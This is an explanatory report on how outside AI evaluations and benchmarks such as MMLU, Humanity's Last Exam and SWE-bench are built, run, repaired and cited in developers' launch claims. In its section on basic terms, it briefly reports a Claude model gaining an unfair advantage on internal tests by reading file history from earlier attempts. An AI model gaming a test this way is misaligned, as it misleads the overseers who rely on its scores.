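# How outside evaluations and benchmarks of AI systems are produced and used by developers

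## What an outside evaluation is and how its result reaches a product page

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly as the process of measuring and anticipating a system's behavioural properties and its impact on society, to inform decisions about its use. Developers, the companies that build the systems, run many of these tests. Universities, non-profit research groups, specialised firms and government institutes run others. A test that someone other than the developer designs or runs is a third-party evaluation.

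When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a chart comparing the model's scores with those of rivals, and often a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. These documents present results of every kind side by side, but most of the testing is the developer's own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to their evaluators and funders, and classed 68% of them as internal. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's summary of the event, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

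### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a small, popular benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. A multi-task benchmark covers many subjects or kinds of task and usually combines the results into one score. According to Burden and colleagues, all benchmarks rest on the premise that under constant test conditions, any difference in results must come from the systems themselves. Evaluation is a broader term that includes benchmarks as well as other tests, such as having a virologist spend a week trying to get useful laboratory advice from a chatbot.

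Test conditions were fairly easy to keep constant when a test meant sending a question and marking the reply. Current systems use tools and work on a task over many steps, so the software around the model has become part of the test. This software, called the harness or scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits that the model works with. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a plainer harness.

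Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, whether through a better harness or a larger budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget.

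Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, or anywhere the model can find them during the test. A model with a web browser, for example, may find a site that reprints the answer. Evaluators usually guard against contamination with a held-out set of questions or answers, which they keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a testing programme built on such hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

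Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the task or the scorer without doing the intended work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a mild case. In the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the file history left by earlier attempts. Saturation means that top scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model performs at a computer's command line, removed saturated tasks in version 4.0.

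### Four questions behind the word "third-party"

A reader can learn very little from the label "third-party". A result may carry it because outsiders wrote the questions, even though the developer ran the test on its own machines with its own harness. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish developing an evaluation from conducting it and interpreting it. They add that these tasks overlap, because interpreting a result well requires knowing how the test was made. A reader needs to find out who wrote the test and who ran it, and also who paid and who decided what to publish.

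A score is called self-reported if the developer ran the test itself, and verified if the benchmark's owner obtained or checked the score under its own rules. A developer's score can differ from an independent tester's without anyone cheating. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings, which testers often don't report. Such a gap is not typical of GPQA-Diamond. In a later article, *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch found that developers' scores on the test match those from independent runs.

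Some evaluators get pre-release access, which lets them test a model before the public can use it, under terms that can cover publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says this review is meant to protect confidential information and catch factual errors.

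Four combinations are common.

| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write, the developer runs | Outsiders, often academics | The developer | The writers' funders for the test, the developer for the run | The developer |
| Outsiders write and run | Outsiders | The same outsiders or others | Often grants and donations, sometimes contracts | The outsiders |
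| The developer commissions | Outsiders, to the developer's order | Either side, or both | The developer | Whoever the contract names |
| Outsiders test before release under an agreement | Usually the outsiders | The outsiders, with pre-release access | The developer, in fees or free use of the model, or the outsiders' own funders | The developer for the system card; the outsiders for their own report, often after the developer's review |

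The same four questions apply to each case below, including FrontierMath, a mathematics test that a developer paid for, and METR's time horizon, an outside measure that developers cite.

### One score, from the first task to the launch

A university group might write a benchmark of 200 bookkeeping tasks. Each task gives a model a set of accounts containing an error, a computer to work on, and an instruction to find and correct the error. Some months later, a developer might announce a new model with a score of 75% on the benchmark.

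That number depends on choices the group made before testing any model. If the answer key is wrong on ten of the 200 tasks, a model that does every task correctly will score only 95%. Vague instructions can also lower scores. Anthropic gives the example of a task that requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the checker looks in one particular place. Its guide also describes a much larger effect on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% until an Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a checker that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because both changes were made together, the two scores don't show how much each contributed. The researcher worked for the model's developer, and developers have more reason to look for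 errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them.

Next the group decides how much to release. If it posts all 200 tasks online, anyone can check them, but they will probably end up in training data. If it holds them back, a developer that wants a score has to let the group run the model, and the public cannot check the tasks and has to trust the group about their quality.

If the group publishes everything and the developer runs the test itself, the developer chooses the harness. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on one popular coding benchmark changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China. No choice is neutral, because a shared harness suits comparisons between models but may leave some of them below their best, while a harness tuned to one model gives a better idea of its ceiling but makes comparison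 harder. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to state whether they are comparing models or estimating what one model can do at its best.

The computing resources used to run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that changed only these resources and kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Under strict limits, some of the tasks crashed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Generous resources also let the model try heavier methods, such as installing large software libraries, which ran out of memory under tight limits. Outsiders who rent access to an open model over the internet face another problem, because some of the hosting companies that Epoch AI tried returned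 errors or cut-off answers, which lowered the score.

Chance also affects the score. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 75%, the standard error from the sample of tasks alone is about 3 percentage points. Models also vary from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks from three models and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A developer that runs the bookkeeping test five times can report the average score or the best one.

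It can also choose what counts as success. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do. If a model solves every task with probability 0.75, and the attempts are independent, then:

- one attempt gives 75%;
- pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%;
- pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

All three figures correctly describe the same model. The first or second may suit a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, and the third may suit a firm that will let the model work unsupervised in its customers' accounts.

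Even the number of problems used to calculate a score can vary. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark because of trouble with the test environments. When a task has no single right answer, a second model often grades the answers, so the choice of grader also affects the score.

The last step is the announcement, for which the developer chooses the benchmarks to show in a marketing chart with room for perhaps ten. It also chooses which rival models to include, and their figures may come from a different harness or number of attempts, which a footnote may or may not explain. A reader can therefore conclude almost nothing from a chart that puts the new model at 75% and a competitor at 73%. Anthropic, whose own models appear on such charts, advises scepticism towards leads of less than 3 percentage points on tests of this kind until the set-ups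 are documented and matched. Common rules might help, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### What developers and evaluators want

Developers say they want outside evaluations as a check on their own work. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists three reasons for such assessments, which are to confirm safety claims, apply independent methods and add expertise. Regulation is another motive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes third-party evaluation, and Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual audit.

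Developers also seek outside evaluations for publicity, a motive they mention less. A good score on an outside test is likely to persuade a buyer more than a good score on the company's own. According to the blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, laboratories are under immense pressure to show leading results, and they choose slightly different ways to report them.

Whether a high score is good depends on the test, however. The developer hopes for a high score on the bookkeeping benchmark, but a low score is reassuring on a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and weak elicitation will produce one. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of under-eliciting their models and of publishing too little for outsiders to tell how badly. OpenAI now agrees that avoidable under-elicitation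 is a measurement failure, without admitting that it under-elicited its own models.

Evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. They also need money. According to its *Support us* page, Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with organisations that work on AI. Academic authors want citations, and a benchmark that appears in every launch announcement gets many. Groups that test for dangerous abilities want to influence whether and how a company releases a model.

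Developers control most of these goods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, plus a few government agencies, and describes the evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from the companies it assesses has an incentive to be lenient. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on results. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but an evaluator with unfavourable findings may still wonder whether it will get access to the next model.

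## MMLU and its successors: building a test of many subjects

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the best-known benchmark that outsiders wrote and developers run themselves. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2020 with six colleagues from Berkeley and three other US universities. For several years afterwards, developers routinely quoted an MMLU score when they launched a model.

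Earlier tests of language ability quickly became too easy. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) recount in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that researchers introduced a set of language tasks called GLUE in 2018, and the top models beat the human score within a year. SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, became too easy about as quickly. By then, models were training on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but neither test showed how much of that material they had learned or could use.

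### Collecting and scoring the questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Many came from practice material for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, some of which are separated by level, such as high-school psychology and professional psychology. In one law question, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model has to decide whether he can recover damages, and on what grounds.

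Each question has four options. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because a program can easily check a letter, while nobody had a reliable standard way to grade free text. They showed the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". Testers call prompting with five examples five-shot prompting. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and they took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as its answer.

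Someone who guesses every time will get about 25%. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, averaged 43.9%, so by this formula it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. The three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The largest version's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

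The human baselines are much rougher than the model scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without testing a panel of experts. They used the 95th-percentile score of real exam-takers where they could find it, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam, and made an "educated guess" for the other subjects.

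### Averages and sampling error

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated accuracy across all the questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. A tester could instead calculate accuracy for each subject and then average the results.

Averaging over questions and averaging over subjects can give very different scores. Suppose a test has 100 physics questions and 900 law questions, and a model gets 90% of the physics and 60% of the law right. It has answered 90 + 540 = 630 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so the average over questions is 63%. The average over subjects is (90 + 60)/2 = 75%. Both are valid, but the average over questions estimates how the model would do on a question picked at random from this collection, while the average over subjects treats physics and law as equally important. For a user who needs help with contracts, the law score is more useful than either average.

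A test is also only a sample of the questions its writers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on 200 questions therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, so the standard error for a model that scores 80% is only 0.3 points. In the smallest subjects, which have 100 questions each, it is 4 points. MMLU is therefore much better for comparing models overall than in a single subject. Averaging over subjects instead of over questions usually adds some noise. In the physics and law example, the standard error is 1.5 points for the average over questions and 1.7 points for the average over subjects, because the 100 physics questions count for half of the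 subject average.

The formula covers only sampling error. It leaves out wrong answer keys and contamination, which is a serious risk for a test whose questions came from public websites.

### Gemini Ultra's 90%

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with an MMLU score of 90.0% and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The launch table listed OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4% for comparison.

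The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's was a five-shot score based on one answer per question. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 answers per question, each with written reasoning. If enough of them agreed, Google used the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model produced by always choosing the most likely next token. This method is stricter than pass@32, which requires only one correct answer out of 32, but it still gives the model much more help than a single attempt.

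Google labelled the methods in the table, and its technical report gave matched figures for both models.

| Model | Five-shot, one answer | 32 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra when each model answered a question once, but lower when each answered it 32 times. The launch table compared Gemini's 32-answer score with GPT-4's published score, which widened Gemini's lead from 2.7 points to 3.6.

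The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts was even weaker. Its margin over the expert baseline was 0.2 points, less than the standard error even with 14,079 questions, and the baseline itself was partly a guess.

### Errors in MMLU

The first large audit of MMLU came out in June 2024, almost four years after the test. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. The experts first checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right and, finally, whether that option matched the answer key. They traced questions to their original sources where they could.

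More than 9% of the MMLU questions checked had an error. But the sample gave every subject equal weight, and the estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions, including a wrong answer key in about a third of them. Many errors arose when the students' material was copied from its source. In some college chemistry questions, for example, part of the question had become option A and option D was missing. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

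Errors in the answer key lower the scores of good models, and Gema and colleagues argue that they also change rankings. For example, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first in virology once they removed the flawed questions. However, the differences in score behind these ranks were small. On the original 100 questions, the model scored 57% and the leaders 60%, a gap well within sampling error. Only 43 questions were left after the removal, and a single question separated the models tied for first from those tied for fifth.

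In another of their examples, GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when they removed the flawed questions. A fall that large would require removing about 84 of every 100 questions, nearly all of which GPT-4 had got right. No subject had an error rate anywhere near that, so something else must have differed between the two measurements. The audit is convincing about the errors, since three annotators who rechecked five of the subjects mostly agreed, but its rankings deserve less trust.

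Gema and colleagues also found hints of contamination. In formal logic and professional law, some models did as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, or better. When the answer key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly should usually give a different answer, so a match suggests that the key was in its training data. The evidence is stronger for logic than for law, where one common flaw is that the question doesn't say which country's law applies. A model that assumes US law can still get such a question right without having trained on the key.

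By January 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a much harder test. If about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are flawed, much of the gap to 100% may come from questions that no model should be expected to get "right". MMLU can no longer distinguish between the best models. A later version, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, which lowers the score from guessing to 10%, but it is also going out of use.

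### BIG-bench and HELM

A small group of researchers chose all of MMLU's subjects, but Google invited anyone to propose tasks for BIG-bench, which appeared in 2022. About 450 authors contributed 204 tasks, and other participants reviewed them in public. The tasks include guessing a film from a string of emoji and finding legal chess moves, and some are small programs that interact with the model.

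This design brings in ideas that no single team would have had. But the collection has no overall plan, so an average over its 204 tasks reflects whatever the contributors found interesting. Google also built models that were tested on BIG-bench, so it is only partly an outside evaluation. Researchers later selected 23 tasks on which models still scored below the average human rater. This subset, BIG-Bench Hard, became more popular than the full collection.

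HELM, also released in 2022, addressed a different weakness. Developers were choosing their own tests and prompts, so two models often had hardly any comparable scores. Stanford University researchers took mostly existing datasets and ran 30 models on them under the same conditions. They reported accuracy and six other measures, including robustness to small changes in wording, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and the toxicity of its answers.

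HELM at first combined its results into a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model won against the other models, averaged over the datasets. A model's win rate depends on which other models are included. If Stanford added ten weak models, every strong model's win rate would rise, even though the strong models had not improved.

Stanford has to pay to run everything itself for each new model, but other researchers use the results. Gema and colleagues, for example, took their list of leading models on MMLU from HELM.

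### Humanity's Last Exam

As AI systems began to get near-perfect scores on the older tests, Hendrycks helped make a new one, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It was a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit he had founded, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. They intended it to be the final academic exam of its kind, with questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

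The organisers paid for questions through a competition. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions competed for a $500,000 prize pool. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) reports that one engineering instructor at Texas A&M University wrote 73 of the public questions.

Each question had to have one clear answer that a reader couldn't quickly find online. The organisers then tested each question on several leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026) reports that question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions the models couldn't answer correctly, and that the organisers kept 2,500 after expert review. Earlier releases were larger, with 3,000 questions at the launch in January 2025 and 2,700 on Scale AI's *Humanity's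 Last Exam (Preview)* page. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

This filter explains most of the low scores at launch. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at about 8%, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Because the organisers had removed questions that such models could answer, these scores show that the filter worked but little about how far the models were from expert knowledge. The scores are above zero partly because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt. The filter also makes early comparisons unfair, because it puts the models used in the filtering at a disadvantage.

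More harmfully, the filter raises the share of questions with wrong answers. When an author submits a question with a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly disagrees with the author, so the question gets through. Suppose that 5% of 70,000 submissions have wrong answers and that the models can answer 85% of the sound questions. The filter would let through 15% of the 66,500 sound questions, or 9,975, and nearly all of the 3,500 bad ones. Bad questions would then make up 26% of those that remain, about five times their original share. These percentages are invented, but any filter of this kind increases the share of bad questions, and the expert reviewers have to correct for that.

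In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for biology, concluded that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues then reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts judged each problem and answer, and the researchers ran several leading models eight times each on every question to expose disagreements. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections and a final expert group decided between them.

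Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed without any change. The team revised another 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The defects it listed include bad formatting and errors in the explanation that accompanies an answer, which need not affect the score. "Uncertain" often means that the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide, so these figures don't show that 73% of HLE is wrong.

The change in scores shows more clearly how much the errors mattered. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. If those questions accounted for the whole gain, they would make up very roughly a quarter of the test. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used AI models to help find the errors. Both are reasons for some caution,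 because a correction that agrees with the models will raise their scores even if it is wrong.

HLE's scores have still risen quickly. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) leaderboard, the top score in April 2025 was 18.57%, plus or minus 1.57 points. Scale sets a model's rank at one more than the number of models that beat it by a statistically significant margin. Seven models with scores from 6.58% to 8.61% shared fourth place because three models beat each of them by such a margin. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science, which reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The organisers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

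Developers still quote HLE scores, as OpenAI did in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

### Combining many tests into one index

Two organisations now combine the results of many benchmarks into a single number, as MMLU did with many subjects. Their methods differ in ways that matter when comparing scores over time.

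Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a technique from school testing. Each model has an unknown ability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and slope a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get 73%, and one 20 points above, 88%. Epoch's software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

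This method doesn't require every model to be tested on every benchmark. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through other models tested on both old and new benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a model that scores 165 is not "10% better" than GPT-5. When Epoch adds benchmarks or models, it recalculates all the scores, so those of older models can shift slightly.

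The method also assumes that one kind of ability explains most of the results. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else will fit this assumption badly, and its index score will depend heavily on which benchmarks it was tested on.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and compares their prices, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. HLE-Diamond, weighted at 10%, is the only remaining descendant of the big academic exams. Most of the other tests ask a model to do a piece of work, such as changing code in a real project or producing files for a client.

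The company runs all of the tests itself under standard settings, which avoids the problem of the Gemini Ultra table, but it still has to put different kinds of results on one scale. The largest test of office work, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating based on comparing two models' work at a time. The company subtracts 500 from this rating and divides the result by 2,000. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a fixed rating of 1,000, which becomes 25%. Since the test has a weight of 15%, this adds 3.75 points to the model's index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have added 7.5 points for the same work.

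An average can also hide very different strengths. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis reports that an average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable.

### What a new version does to a score

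Artificial Analysis changes its index often, mostly to remove saturated tests. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported. The leading scores since then are hard to interpret without the version numbers.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Two tests of multi-step tasks added | 73 |
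| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro and two other tests dropped, three harder ones added | 50 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New models as graders | 63, Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Harder versions of older tests, after version 4.2 had dropped GPQA-Diamond | 53, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |

The top score fell between August and September because the test got harder, not because the best models got worse. One of the additions in version 4.2 was GDP.pdf, which has questions about long professional documents and on which an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had the highest score on it, 33.2%. If a test on which a model scores 33.2% replaces one on which it scored 90%, and the weight is 10%, the same model's index falls by 5.7 points.

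Version 5.0 repeated HLE's method of filtering on a smaller scale. The new edition of CritPt, a set of physics research problems, had 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 10 of the others would score 57% on the full set and 25% on the remaining 40. Removing problems that every model solves makes differences between models easier to see, but the new scores can't be meaningfully compared with last year's.

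In August the company upgraded the AI models that mark many of the answers, and scores rose slightly but the rankings stayed largely the same, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It is therefore better to compare two models using scores from the same version of the index. A reader following progress over a year can look for a model that the company has tested on both versions.

AI developers are financially connected to both indices. Epoch AI acknowledges that Google DeepMind, whose models appear in its rankings, supported the research behind the Capabilities Index, but describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights. Artificial Analysis publishes its index for free and earns money by selling subscriptions and private benchmarking to businesses, including developers of the models it ranks.

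## SWE-bench: a coding test that developers adopted, repaired and dropped

Unlike the free-text answers that MMLU avoided, computer code is easy to mark, because a program can run it and check what it does. SWE-bench, which a team led from Princeton University released in October 2023, uses this to test whether a model can fix real software faults. Developers adopted it as a standard coding score. OpenAI later paid to repair it, then stopped using it and recommended another test, which it also rejected less than five months later.

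### Turning bug reports into tasks

Open-source projects already hold the material for such a benchmark. Many of them keep their code on the website GitHub, where a user who finds a bug can write a report called an issue. A programmer may then propose a change to the code, called a pull request. It often includes new tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and check the result. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the code.

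Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the cases where the software installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

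A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove. It never sees the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place;
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, and so show whether the patch has broken anything else.

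The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed 33 of them. No model in 2023 could read that much at once, so a search program picked out files for it. In almost half of the tasks, the search program, with one common setting, missed every file that the human programmer had changed. Claude 2 had the best score, 1.96%. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, it scored 4.8%, so the first scores partly measured how well the search program worked.

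Few people paid attention to SWE-bench at first. According to Latent Space's interview with Yang, *State of code evals after SWE-bench*, that changed when the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin. Two weeks before the launch, the company had emailed Yang to say "we have a good number".

### A good task and a bad one

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called kernS that turns text into a formula. A user reported that "(2*x)/(x-1)" produced an error because the code used a variable named kern before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the SWE-bench task based on this report as an example of a good one.

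The model receives this report and the SymPy code from before the fix. It has to find kernS, work out how the program can reach the faulty line before kern has a value, and write a patch. The grader runs a hidden test that gives kernS the same text and checks that the result is 2x/(x − 1). This test crashes on the old code. The grader also reruns the tests that passed before.

OpenAI's reviewers found no fault with this task, since the report describes the problem clearly and the test checks for that problem. But the test checks only one formula, so a patch that handled that formula as a special case and left the bug in place for others would also pass.

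The same announcement describes a bad task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they are missing something. A sensible programmer might make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to retire it. The hidden test checks for the exact two-sentence warning they agreed on in a discussion that the model can't see, so the model would have to guess the wording to pass.

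### OpenAI's repair

OpenAI hired 93 Python programmers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three programmers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much necessary information the issue left out, and again on how likely the tests were to fail a correct solution. OpenAI dropped any task that received a 2 or a 3 from any of the three on either scale. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, more often because of the tests than because of the issue text. From the 540 or so that remained, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. It published the resulting set of 500 tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

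GPT-4o's score with the same harness rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise came from easier tasks. Reviewers estimated that a programmer could finish over 90% of the Verified tasks in less than an hour, compared with 78% of the original ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which supports OpenAI's view that the original test underestimated models' abilities. The two scores imply that GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of the tasks the review removed, so many of those were probably unfair but not impossible.

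A company has a commercial motive to repair a test when the repair doubles its score, but OpenAI gave a safety reason. It was using SWE-bench to judge how well a model could act on its own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for tracking catastrophic risks. Underestimating a model is dangerous for that purpose. Both motives favoured removing tasks that unfairly lowered scores. Reviewers had no separate rating for tests that were too easy to pass, though they could report them in a comment box.

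Jimenez and Yang worked on the repair and signed the announcement. OpenAI published all the reviewers' ratings, so outsiders could check its choices. OpenAI's rivals soon quoted scores on Verified too.

### The same test under different settings

Those scores came from different set-ups. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Anthropic later got the rest to run and used all 500.

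Anthropic also changed other settings between launches. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It averaged Opus 4.5's score over 5 attempts and Opus 4.6's, with reasoning on, over 25. Google averaged Gemini 3's score over 10 attempts, and OpenAI averaged o3-mini's over 4.

Of these differences, tools, reasoning and token limits affect scores more than the number of attempts or which tasks are left out. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks could in theory score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, but the effect is probably much smaller in practice. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs, calculated that doing the same on a public leaderboard would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Averaging more attempts reduces noise but doesn't systematically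 raise the score. By contrast, models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and it removed the older results from its default chart.

By then the gaps between new models were tiny. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* points out that the reported score fell by 0.1 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. That is half a task out of 500, and Anthropic had tested the two models with different reasoning settings.

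The Princeton team's SWE-bench website offers a fairer comparison. By default, it shows scores on Verified from the same small harness for every model, and it marks the runs that the team performed or checked.

### The audit of February 2026

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the remaining tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every flaw they reported.

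OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests load a function named get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue. If a model chooses another name, the tests can't start. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One of these tasks came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs. The task described only one, but the tests covered all three.

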